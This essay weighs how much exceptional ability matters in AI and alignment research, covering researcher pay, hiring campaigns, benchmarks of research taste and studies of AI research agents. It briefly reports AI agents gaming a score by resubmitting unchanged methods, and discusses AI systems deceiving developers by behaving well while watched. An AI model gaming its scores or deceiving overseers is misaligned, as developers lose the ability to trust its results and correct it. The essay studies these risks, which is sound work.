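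Many of the best-paid researchers also manage teams. Epoch AI gives the example of Noam Brown of OpenAI, who recently called himself a manager. A manager who makes each of 50 people 10% more productive adds as much as five extra people would, even if her own experiments are no better than theirs. Some of that effect requires research ability, because a manager with poor research taste would send all 50 in the wrong direction.

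A race between companies increases the value of any advantage. If a company believes that the winner will gain $10 trillion, raising its chance of winning by one hundredth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend enormous sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society. Pay may therefore be a poor estimate of research output, since two laboratories could each pay $100 million to take one researcher from the other without expecting much more research in total.

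The leading AI companies also have a very high market value for their size, about $14.2 million per employee in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. High pay across their workforce partly reflects investors' expectations, so pay would fall if those expectations fell, even if employees' ability stayed the same.

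Researchers also give up pay for things they value. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions studies showing that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. Part of the pay gap between universities and AI laboratories could therefore be compensation for secrecy.

A survey could separate some of these explanations by asking managers what they would pay for the same person without her inside knowledge, without her team, or if no rival were bidding for her. None of the surveys described here included such questions.

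### Meta's hiring campaign

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI laboratories by hiring their staff. It reportedly offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Marketplace, *Can you buy wins in sports... or the AI talent wars?*). A researcher at the start-up Thinking Machines told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had turned down a deal worth $1.5 billion. Sanders and Schneier describe another reported offer of $250 million over four years to a researcher who had cofounded a company that trained AI agents to use computers.

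Meta has since released new models, including Muse Spark 1.1, but had not taken the lead by November 2026, when the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

This outcome is compatible with almost any view of ability. The new researchers may have been no better than the people Meta already had, or they may have been much better, and Meta would have fallen even further behind without them. They may also have needed more time, or something else may have held them back, such as poor data or disagreements about strategy. Nobody can observe what Meta would have built without the new hires. The offers are also poor evidence of how many exceptional people arrived, because researchers turned some offers down.

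Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. A company that spends heavily on people usually spends heavily on chips too, and the people it hires bring secrets as well as ability. Hiring stars from a rival also weakens the rival, so a company could move up the rankings without doing any better research.

Ashish Nanda of Harvard Business School studied top stock market analysts and found that they performed less well after moving to new firms. He thinks their old teams were part of the reason for their success. A hire sometimes brings part of the team along. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* traces the movement of AI research from universities to large companies back to a professor who sold a start-up to Google and joined Google with two of his graduate students.

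The evidence from sport is mixed. Eric Anicich, a management professor, and his coauthors found that in games that need close cooperation, such as basketball, teams with the most stars did worse than teams with a more ordinary mix of players. In European football, where clubs face almost no limits on spending, the economist Stefan Szymanski says the biggest spenders generally win the most. American leagues often cap salaries, which may hide the advantage of spending more.

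An AI laboratory resembles a basketball team when its researchers have to share one large training run, because five people who each want to direct the run could easily get in one another's way. The comparison is weaker when researchers can test separate ideas on small models. Szymanski's observation is about total spending on players, so it is some evidence that money can buy talented teams but little evidence of how much one star adds.

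### The objection that science is teamwork

Sanders and Schneier, writing in *Nature*, reject the idea behind the highest salaries. They call the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as others, a legend as old as the software industry. They argue that teams do the most important science and that money is better spent building strong institutions than betting on individuals.

Sanders and Schneier cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. The best-known papers of highly cited scientists also tend to have many authors, and the teams that Nobel laureates publish with have grown over time. Sanders and Schneier's examples include the detection of gravitational waves and DeepMind's work on protein structures.

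This is good evidence that modern discoveries need many people, but it doesn't show that each of those people is easy to replace. In Kremer's O-ring model, every worker's reliability matters more in longer projects. A team of 100 might depend on two members for its main idea and on everyone else to carry it out. Ambitious projects also attract both more people and more citations, which weakens the comparison between large and small teams. DeepMind belongs to Google, one of the companies that Sanders and Schneier criticise for spending lavishly on top talent, so its success is a questionable example of the alternative to such spending.

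The reported $250 million for one researcher could instead pay 1,250 postdoctoral researchers $50,000 a year for four years. At a laboratory with no spare compute, most of them could run few experiments. In fields that need little compute, or where a shortage of posts keeps capable people out, they might produce far more than the one researcher would.

Sanders and Schneier also have a different goal from a company racing its competitors. They want universities to raise pay for students and postdocs and limit it for senior scientists, partly because public research provides independent criticism and trains the next generation. They cite a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave universities for industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.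 If the most promising young researchers are anywhere near that much more likely to leave, a high salary may make sense for the company and still reduce the amount of good research that anyone else can read or build on.

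## Tests of research judgement in people and AI systems

The surveys of laboratory staff collected guesses about how much research taste varies. A controlled test can separate choosing good research from carrying it out. Researchers can ask people or AI models to judge proposals that those judges will not carry out. Researchers can also give a research question to AI agents, which can write code and run experiments cheaply, and see whether the agents produce good research.

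### Building a test from research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have led to it. One question was why defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues added their own questions and ended up with 45. The model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and automated graders helped cut each set of 80 to three.

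Ten researchers from MATS, an AI safety fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, judged the resulting 135 proposals. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each one from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer. Baig and colleagues limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

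The estimate of how well a human expert would do comes from comparing these answers with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time. This figure measures agreement between researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones would lead to better research.

### How often researchers agree

The 77% also depends on the filtering. The table shows how often researchers agreed about proposals written for the same question.

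| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure rests on only 18 pairs. Without any filtering, two researchers agreed hardly more often than two coins would. If scores follow a bell curve and $\rho$ is the correlation between two researchers' scores, then

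$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

and 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

This could mean that most researchers have poor judgement, but the proposals may also have been too similar to tell apart. The automated graders had already removed most of the weaker ones, and reviewers agree less when proposals are closer in quality. The researchers also had little time. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

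Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. More time would probably fix the misreadings, but only an experiment could settle whether a technique works.

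TASTE is poorly suited to finding exceptional researchers. Someone with much better judgement than her peers would often disagree with them, and the benchmark would count those disagreements as mistakes. Two of the ten researchers also supplied 65 of its 92 answers, and four supplied none.

### Model scores by release date

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Guessing would give 50%.

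| Released | Models | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | 2 | 55% | 56% (Haiku 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3 | 47% | 56% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| April to May 2026 | 4 | 53% | 56% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| June 2026 | 3 | 53% | 60% (Fable 5) |
| July 2026 | 7 | 52% | 59% (Kimi K3) |

The averages show no upward trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, scored 45% when it had to judge them.

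Even the best score is weak evidence of judgement. On 92 pairs, scores from guessing would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computing power to reason with, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which suggests some real ability. But these scores also imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues think the models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

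The gap between people and models is also less certain than it appears, because four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those 40 pairs, human agreement drops to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

Another reader objected that the people had discussed their judgements while the models had not, and that people agreed no better than chance before the discussion. Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. They replied that a model can use extra reasoning time in place of a discussion, though only Fable 5 consistently did better with more reasoning time.

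### Citations or later papers as the right answer

TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite, ranks papers by citation growth instead of expert opinion. It covers 38 papers from early 2024, all on training language models through trial and error, and measures how many citations each gained per month over 15 months. Models read a short description of the main idea in each of two papers and predicted which paper would gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introductions and methods, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.53 with the citation ranking, but those passages often hint at the results. No people took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better than the models.

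Which skill a test measures depends on what it counts as the right answer. Suppose one paper describes a trick that makes training 5% cheaper, and another shows that a popular safety method fails. The trick will probably get more citations because its field is much larger. A model good at predicting citations would choose the trick, but safety researchers might well prefer the other paper. A model trained to do well on TastyBench might learn to predict what researchers in large fields find useful, while one trained on TASTE might learn a small group's preferences, including any mistaken beliefs its members share.

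One reader of TastyBench proposed judging answers by what later worked. A tester could take a model whose training data ends just after researchers published a new defence against attacks, ask it how to break the defence, and compare its answer with the attack that eventually succeeded. People from other fields who hadn't heard of the attack could take the same test.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how closely AI agents' research proposals matched the work people did next. They gave the agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published from January to August 2026. They also measured how closely the human papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level of similarity in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often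 chose the same problems and general methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches and research plans.

More attempts didn't make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues used up to 17 times as many proposals, the match with human papers stopped improving far below the human level. This looks like the apple-picking model, in which extra searchers with the same limited reach keep finding the same ideas.

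Scoring proposals by whether they match human papers could reward following fashion, and an unusual proposal might be better than anything people published. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so they were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities.

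Even so, the comparison favours people, because someone writing in the summer of 2026 had seen half a year of results that the agents had not. The scores also probably depend on more than research ability, since an older model did better than a newer one. With no guidance on topics, Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, matched 4.3% of the content of human ideas in machine-learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, matched 1.4%. The human level was 13.6%.

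### A taste test for fellowship applicants

These benchmarks compare AI models with people, but not people with each other. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on a test in which 393 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted, including 47% of those in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one 63% of the time.

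A separate score for research, technical and soft skills predicted the rankings about equally well (62%), but its correlation with the taste test was only 0.03. If taste is really almost independent of other research skills, a laboratory that hires for engineering ability does little to select for taste.

The true correlation is probably higher, because applicants had to do well on the skills score to reach this stage, and this range restriction weakens the correlation. Mentors seem to have known the test results, which could have influenced their rankings, and a mentor's ranking doesn't measure later research.

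The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Some of them may have been strong applicants anyway. But if AI help was enough to earn a top score, the test probably measures something easier than the judgements in TASTE.

### Abundant engineering and weak judgement

AI agents offer another way to test how much judgement matters, because they can do a lot of engineering without being equally good at everything else. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables of figures has changed from the kind it was designed for. The researchers who had spent months on those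 papers graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering for the research itself. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

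Both authors thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The problems came when the agents had to decide what the evidence meant and what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests. It then spent its time on a paper arguing that no such approach would work, although it had more than 100 hours left to start again.

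The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same problems, although the agent spent its entire budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the problems came from one model or one set of software.

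Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. But nearly all of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. That prediction was wrong, so the finding of strong engineering and weak judgement didn't simply confirm the team's expectations.

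The result fits a bottleneck model of research better than one in which skills add up. If engineering could make up for judgement, agents with this much engineering capacity should have made substantial progress on the questions, but they produced only a few minor findings that interested the authors.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a very different result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and shared the result with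 the others.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much a method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

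The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, and their best methods worked in larger models too. These methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, so the improvements are unlikely to come just from exploiting the scoring.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues tested all 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $130 excludes the cost of the processors, and neither figure includes the cost of building the benchmarks.

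Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest between the researchers and the agents. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The participants also may not represent the best alignment researchers.

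The number of attempts alone could account for the agents' win. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with the same spread for agents and people. The best of 150 ideas is on average 2.6 standard deviations (SD) above the agents' mean, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, is 1.0 SD above the human mean. The agents' best idea would then match the best human idea on average even if their typical idea were 1.6 SD worse. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but the agents built on one another's results and often used similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach.

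Luck may also explain part of the best score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of these involved an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

In a further experiment that bears more directly on the value of human judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The average results were about the same. All the runs used the same literature survey, and the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, so the experiment tests only whether a human starting point helps. One or two excellent human ideas could also have helped a lot without changing the average much.

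Success was measurable because people had already decided what counted as a failure and built benchmarks for it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. Much of alignment research also lacks such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where people can't easily check the answer, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

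### Whether cheap execution makes exceptional people more valuable

When AI speeds up the work of a research project, it changes which abilities are valuable. Take again a 20-week project in which choosing the question takes one week. If AI does the other 19 weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.9 weeks and a researcher completes almost seven times as many. Someone who chooses questions worth twice as much is still twice as productive as her colleagues, but the extra value she produces each year is almost seven times what it was. Someone who did the work twice as fast as her colleagues used to be 1.9 times as productive, but she loses that advantage if AI does the work for everyone.

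The people who gain most may therefore be those whose weakest skill is the one AI supplies. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of judgement and engineering. Ana scores 2 for judgement and 0.5 for engineering, and Ben's scores are the reverse, so each has an output of 0.8. If AI raises both people's engineering to 4, Ana's output rises to 2.67, three times Ben's 0.89. The weak correlation in the MATS test suggests there may be many people like Ana.

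Judgement can also become less valuable when experiments are easy to run. If a test takes half an hour and gives a clear score, a laboratory can try 150 ideas instead of paying someone to pick the best one. The runs that began with human ideas suggest that this already applies to some alignment problems. The most valuable human contribution may then be to notice a failure that nobody has measured and build a good test for it.

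This kind of search depends on quick, inexpensive tests as well as cheap labour. If each test took a week, running 150 of them one after another would take almost three years, and running them all at once would need 150 times the equipment. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, which would make each test slow and expensive. Choosing the right experiment would then matter more, as it does in the largest experiments at AI laboratories.

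Checking papers can also become the bottleneck. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts spent days on each review. If agents produced ten papers a week and each took an expert two days to assess, a laboratory would need four full-time experts to keep up. People who could spot a worthless paper in an hour would then be very valuable.

Neither study compared how much stronger and weaker researchers gain from AI help. One could test this by measuring researchers' judgement first, giving AI agents to a randomly chosen half of them, and having other experts grade everyone's results without knowing who had help. If the agents widened the gap in results between researchers with good and poor judgement, that would mean judgement makes more difference when AI makes research easier to carry out.

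Any such premium would last only as long as AI systems remained worse judges than the best people. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on TASTE. Scores up to July 2026 have not risen steadily, but a benchmark with 92 pairs could easily miss a modest improvement.

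## Whether alignment rewards ability differently from capabilities work

Very little of the measured evidence on ability comes from alignment research, which may differ from the fields studied. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes the most detailed comparison between alignment and capabilities work. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons why making people more intelligent might increase the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One is that the extra intelligence would be more useful in capabilities research than in alignment research.

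He doesn't present this as his settled view. He warns that he thinks many of the reasons he lists are untrue or wrongly emphasised, though some give him pause. He also assumes that alignment is extremely hard and that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first.

### Experiments, combinations and serial work

According to Benson-Tilsen, capabilities researchers have more to work on than alignment researchers. They can run many experiments, improve systems that already partly work, and easily see what current systems do badly. Most of the important alignment problems will appear only in an AGI, so experiments on today's systems reveal little about them. Alignment researchers often lack even the concepts to ask the right questions. Progress in neighbouring fields such as computer hardware and neuroscience also helps more with building some kind of mind than with building a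 safe one.

He adds that ideas in capabilities research combine more easily. A new training method might work with many network designs and data sets. If researchers can combine any two ideas, going from 10 ideas to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Ideas in alignment often describe constraints that any solution must respect, which are harder to build on. But constraints can compound too. If each one rules out half of the remaining approaches, ten of them leave about one in a thousand, which would save later researchers a lot of wasted work.

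He also considers alignment more serial, because a researcher has to understand most of the known constraints before she can tell where to look. He compares this to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods can't settle it, and someone who doesn't know those proofs will probably choose a method that can't work. He isn't sure how well the example fits, since the proofs may not have depended on one another.

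Suppose a solution takes ten ideas, each building on the last and taking two years to find. Doubling the number of researchers might leave the total at 20 years, while making the same researchers twice as fast would cut it to ten. If the ideas were independent, either change could halve the time. So serial work makes extra people less valuable without making ability less valuable. A shortage of experiments can have the same effect if a very able researcher can use reasoning to answer questions that others would have to test.

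### Traits that IQ tests miss

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment depends more than capabilities work on traits only loosely related to IQ. These include wisdom, patience, the humility to look for flaws in one's own ideas, the sanity to stay grounded without feedback from reality, and a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail or be attacked. He expects the need for these traits to reduce the gains from intelligence amplification. They could act as a multiplier, so that a shortage of them shrinks the gains, or as a bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, where the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall speedup.

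Low patience reduces the percentage gain from greater technical skill if patience is a bottleneck, but not if output is simply skill multiplied by patience. For example, suppose output is the harmonic mean of the two. If both start at 1, doubling technical skill raises output by 33%. If patience starts at 0.25 instead, doubling technical skill raises output by only 11%.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these rules fits alignment research, or whether the traits matter less in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher planning a training run that will occupy a whole data centre for months also needs to be patient and good at spotting her own mistakes.

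### Extremely able and moderately able people

Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment would gain most from having more people who are extremely intelligent, while capabilities research would also gain from having more who are moderately intelligent. If he is right, the effect of intelligence amplification depends on how many people of each kind it produces.

If amplification raised the IQ of everyone in a group of a million by one SD, the number above 130 would rise sevenfold, from about 23,000 to 159,000, and the number above 160 would rise 43-fold, from about 32 to 1,350. If alignment needs people above 160 and most capabilities work needs only people above 130, the pool of potential alignment researchers would grow by a much larger factor than the pool for most capabilities work. But AI companies would want the same 1,350 people and could offer them more money. Benson-Tilsen expects pay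 and status to draw many of them into capabilities work.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally wouldn't be enough if alignment is on track to finish after AGI arrives. If AGI is 20 years away and alignment would take 30, doubling the speed of both brings them to 10 and 15 years, and AGI still comes first. On these figures, alignment finishes first only if its speed-up factor is more than 1.5 times that of capabilities research.

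Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas, and "Blue" work, which explores new ones. He expects greater intelligence to speed up Blue research more directly, because it depends more on very difficult ideas, while money and publicity attract more people to Red research. Blue research might therefore reward exceptional ability for much the same reasons as alignment does.

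### When there is no second try

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen starts from a similar shortage of feedback but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion, that extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. People trying to build any AGI at all can learn from their failures and try again, but people trying to build a safe one may get no second chance, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. They therefore can't substitute experiments for theory and foresight.

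An abler team's relative advantage shrinks as the number of tries grows. Suppose an ordinary team's plan has a 10% chance of working and an abler team's has a 20% chance. With one try, the abler team is twice as likely to succeed. With 20 independent tries, the ordinary team succeeds at least once 88% of the time and the abler team 99% of the time.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a similar view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He thinks people doing ordinary science would find out which alignment ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. On this view, exceptional ability is valuable because it might make up for the lack of time and retries.

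Researchers can still make many mistakes on paper and on weak systems before the try that matters. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that many problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers, won't show up in weak systems. He reasons that if this deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of them will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to guess what those problems are. The midway position is also a guess, made without knowing the rest of the sequence, so the argument gives a reason for caution but no real estimate of how many problems will come late.

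Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the ability they have in mind in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell the difference between feeling that they had discovered how to make gold and actually having discovered it. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting an idea to work when it wouldn't.

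This is a claim about judging one's own ideas, which may not improve in step with other kinds of intelligence. Isaac Newton, for example, practised alchemy for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that researchers would need to be more able than Newton, but this is hard to check because nobody has observed such people. They also don't expect a lone genius to be enough. Their plan needs many enhanced researchers, years or decades for them to work, and a halt to advanced AI development in the meantime.

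### Einstein and the Manhattan Project

In an online exchange with Benson-Tilsen, one reader argued that a single person about 7 standard deviations above average in ability would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success. Both meant ability in a broad sense that goes beyond IQ, and the reader included sanity and drive. He gave the example of Einstein, who he guessed had found general relativity about three times faster than the rest of physics would have. He thought a huge project wouldn't have helped, because few physicists understood the theory even after Einstein published it.

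Benson-Tilsen disagreed, arguing that a genius still has only one pair of hands, can attend to only one thing at a time, and may not want to work on the problem. He preferred many geniuses, as on the Manhattan Project. He also doubted the reader's suggestion that ability becomes far more powerful at around 6.3 SD. The reader admitted that this suggestion was based on a handful of famous people and might be wrong.

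Einstein is good evidence that one person can find a deep theory with very little data. The factor of three is a guess, since nobody can observe how physics would have developed without him. He also didn't work entirely alone. His friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, helped him with the geometry, and another mathematician, David Hilbert, was close to the same equations in late 1915 after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. The hardest part may have been seeing what kind of theory to look for, after which other people could help.

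General relativity also took several tries. Einstein and Grossmann published a version with the wrong equations in 1913, and Einstein corrected them two years later. He could check the result against a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. He later spent about thirty years trying to unite gravity and electromagnetism in one theory, without success. He presumably still had his ability, so ability wasn't enough to guarantee a result. People remember general relativity because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed.

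The Manhattan Project is weak evidence about problems of this kind, because physicists already understood nuclear fission when it began. They knew what they wanted to build, could split the work among thousands of people, and could pursue several ways of producing bomb material at once. They also tested parts of the design before using them. These conditions all made additional people more useful. The project's success suggests that many able people can quickly solve a problem that someone has already defined, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could define it.

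One part of the project did resemble the problem Yudkowsky describes. Before the first test, a few physicists had to work out whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not learn the answer from a failed experiment, and their calculations were right. But American weapon designers later overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and in 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Very able people can therefore sometimes answer such questions by theory alone, but not reliably.

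### Alignment as ordinary science

Much alignment research doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen's description. In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to judge research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. Normal science has no single number to improve, but researchers can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree afterward.

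Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research works like normal science, for example experiments on how models generalise from their training. He also thinks capabilities researchers have to form hypotheses and choose between experiments, not just improve numbers, so on this view the two fields overlap a good deal. He finds alignment research hardest to evaluate when it is conceptual, such as developing theories of agency or criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet.

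Some research moves from one group to another. Early proposals for having AI systems debate each other, so that people could judge answers too difficult to check directly, began as conceptual work, but better models have since made such ideas easier to test. This weakens the premise that most of the important problems will stay out of reach until someone builds AGI. Research could also shift toward experiments that need a great deal of compute, as the largest capabilities experiments already do. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary training turned out to produce models that secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to train new models from scratch to study the problem.

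Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think conceptual research is almost the only kind that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He is cautiously optimistic that empirical work can do most of what is needed to build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best people. He expects the later goal of building a safe superintelligence to take more conceptual research. If he is right, the next stage of alignment can use many competent experimenters, even if a later stage depends on rare insight.

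In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that few alignment researchers were working on the central difficulty of supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's team for this had about seven people, and he didn't count them among the company's most legendary researchers. But he thought the problem was solvable and wanted the best machine-learning researchers to run experiments on it, in an effort on the scale of the American programme to develop covid vaccines. Yudkowsky had been just as critical of the field a year earlier, but he thought a billion dollars would mostly produce noise because the field couldn't recognise real progress. Their disagreement about whether more people would help is therefore largely about whether experiments can reveal which ideas are good.

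### Whom alignment organisations want to hire

Hiring managers have to decide what kinds of ability they need, so their views provide some evidence. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a study by the fellowship programme MATS, describes three types of researcher, based on interviews with 31 researchers, leaders and funders in AI safety. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

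| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI laboratories | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Laboratories had a large backlog of experiments. A reader suggested that 100 people working on one research direction would already have found most of the easy results, but a co-author of the study replied that the number was probably far higher. He compared the field to a period in physics when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, a remark he attributed to Paul Dirac. On this view, alignment has plenty of use for moderately able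 people.

Even so, the mix of skills on a team may matter more than its size. The same author guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more than 30 Iterators on a project to understand the inner workings of models. An Anthropic employee replied that their team needed managers most, and that one of its main results would have been impossible without very strong engineers.

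The interviews are weak evidence about how valuable new ideas are. Most small organisations form around one Connector's ideas and then look for people to carry them out. As one reader pointed out, asking such an organisation how many Connectors it needs is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews also leave out organisations that don't exist yet because nobody has had the idea for them. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good because many people had bad ones.

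yams and colleagues also found that a few interviewees would pick out promising Connectors by general intelligence or a programming test. Most trusted long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Several growing organisations thought that research vision tended to go with a weaker ability to compromise, which would make a person with both especially rare. These are impressions from interviews, but they support the premise that raw technical ability isn't enough for the most original alignment work.

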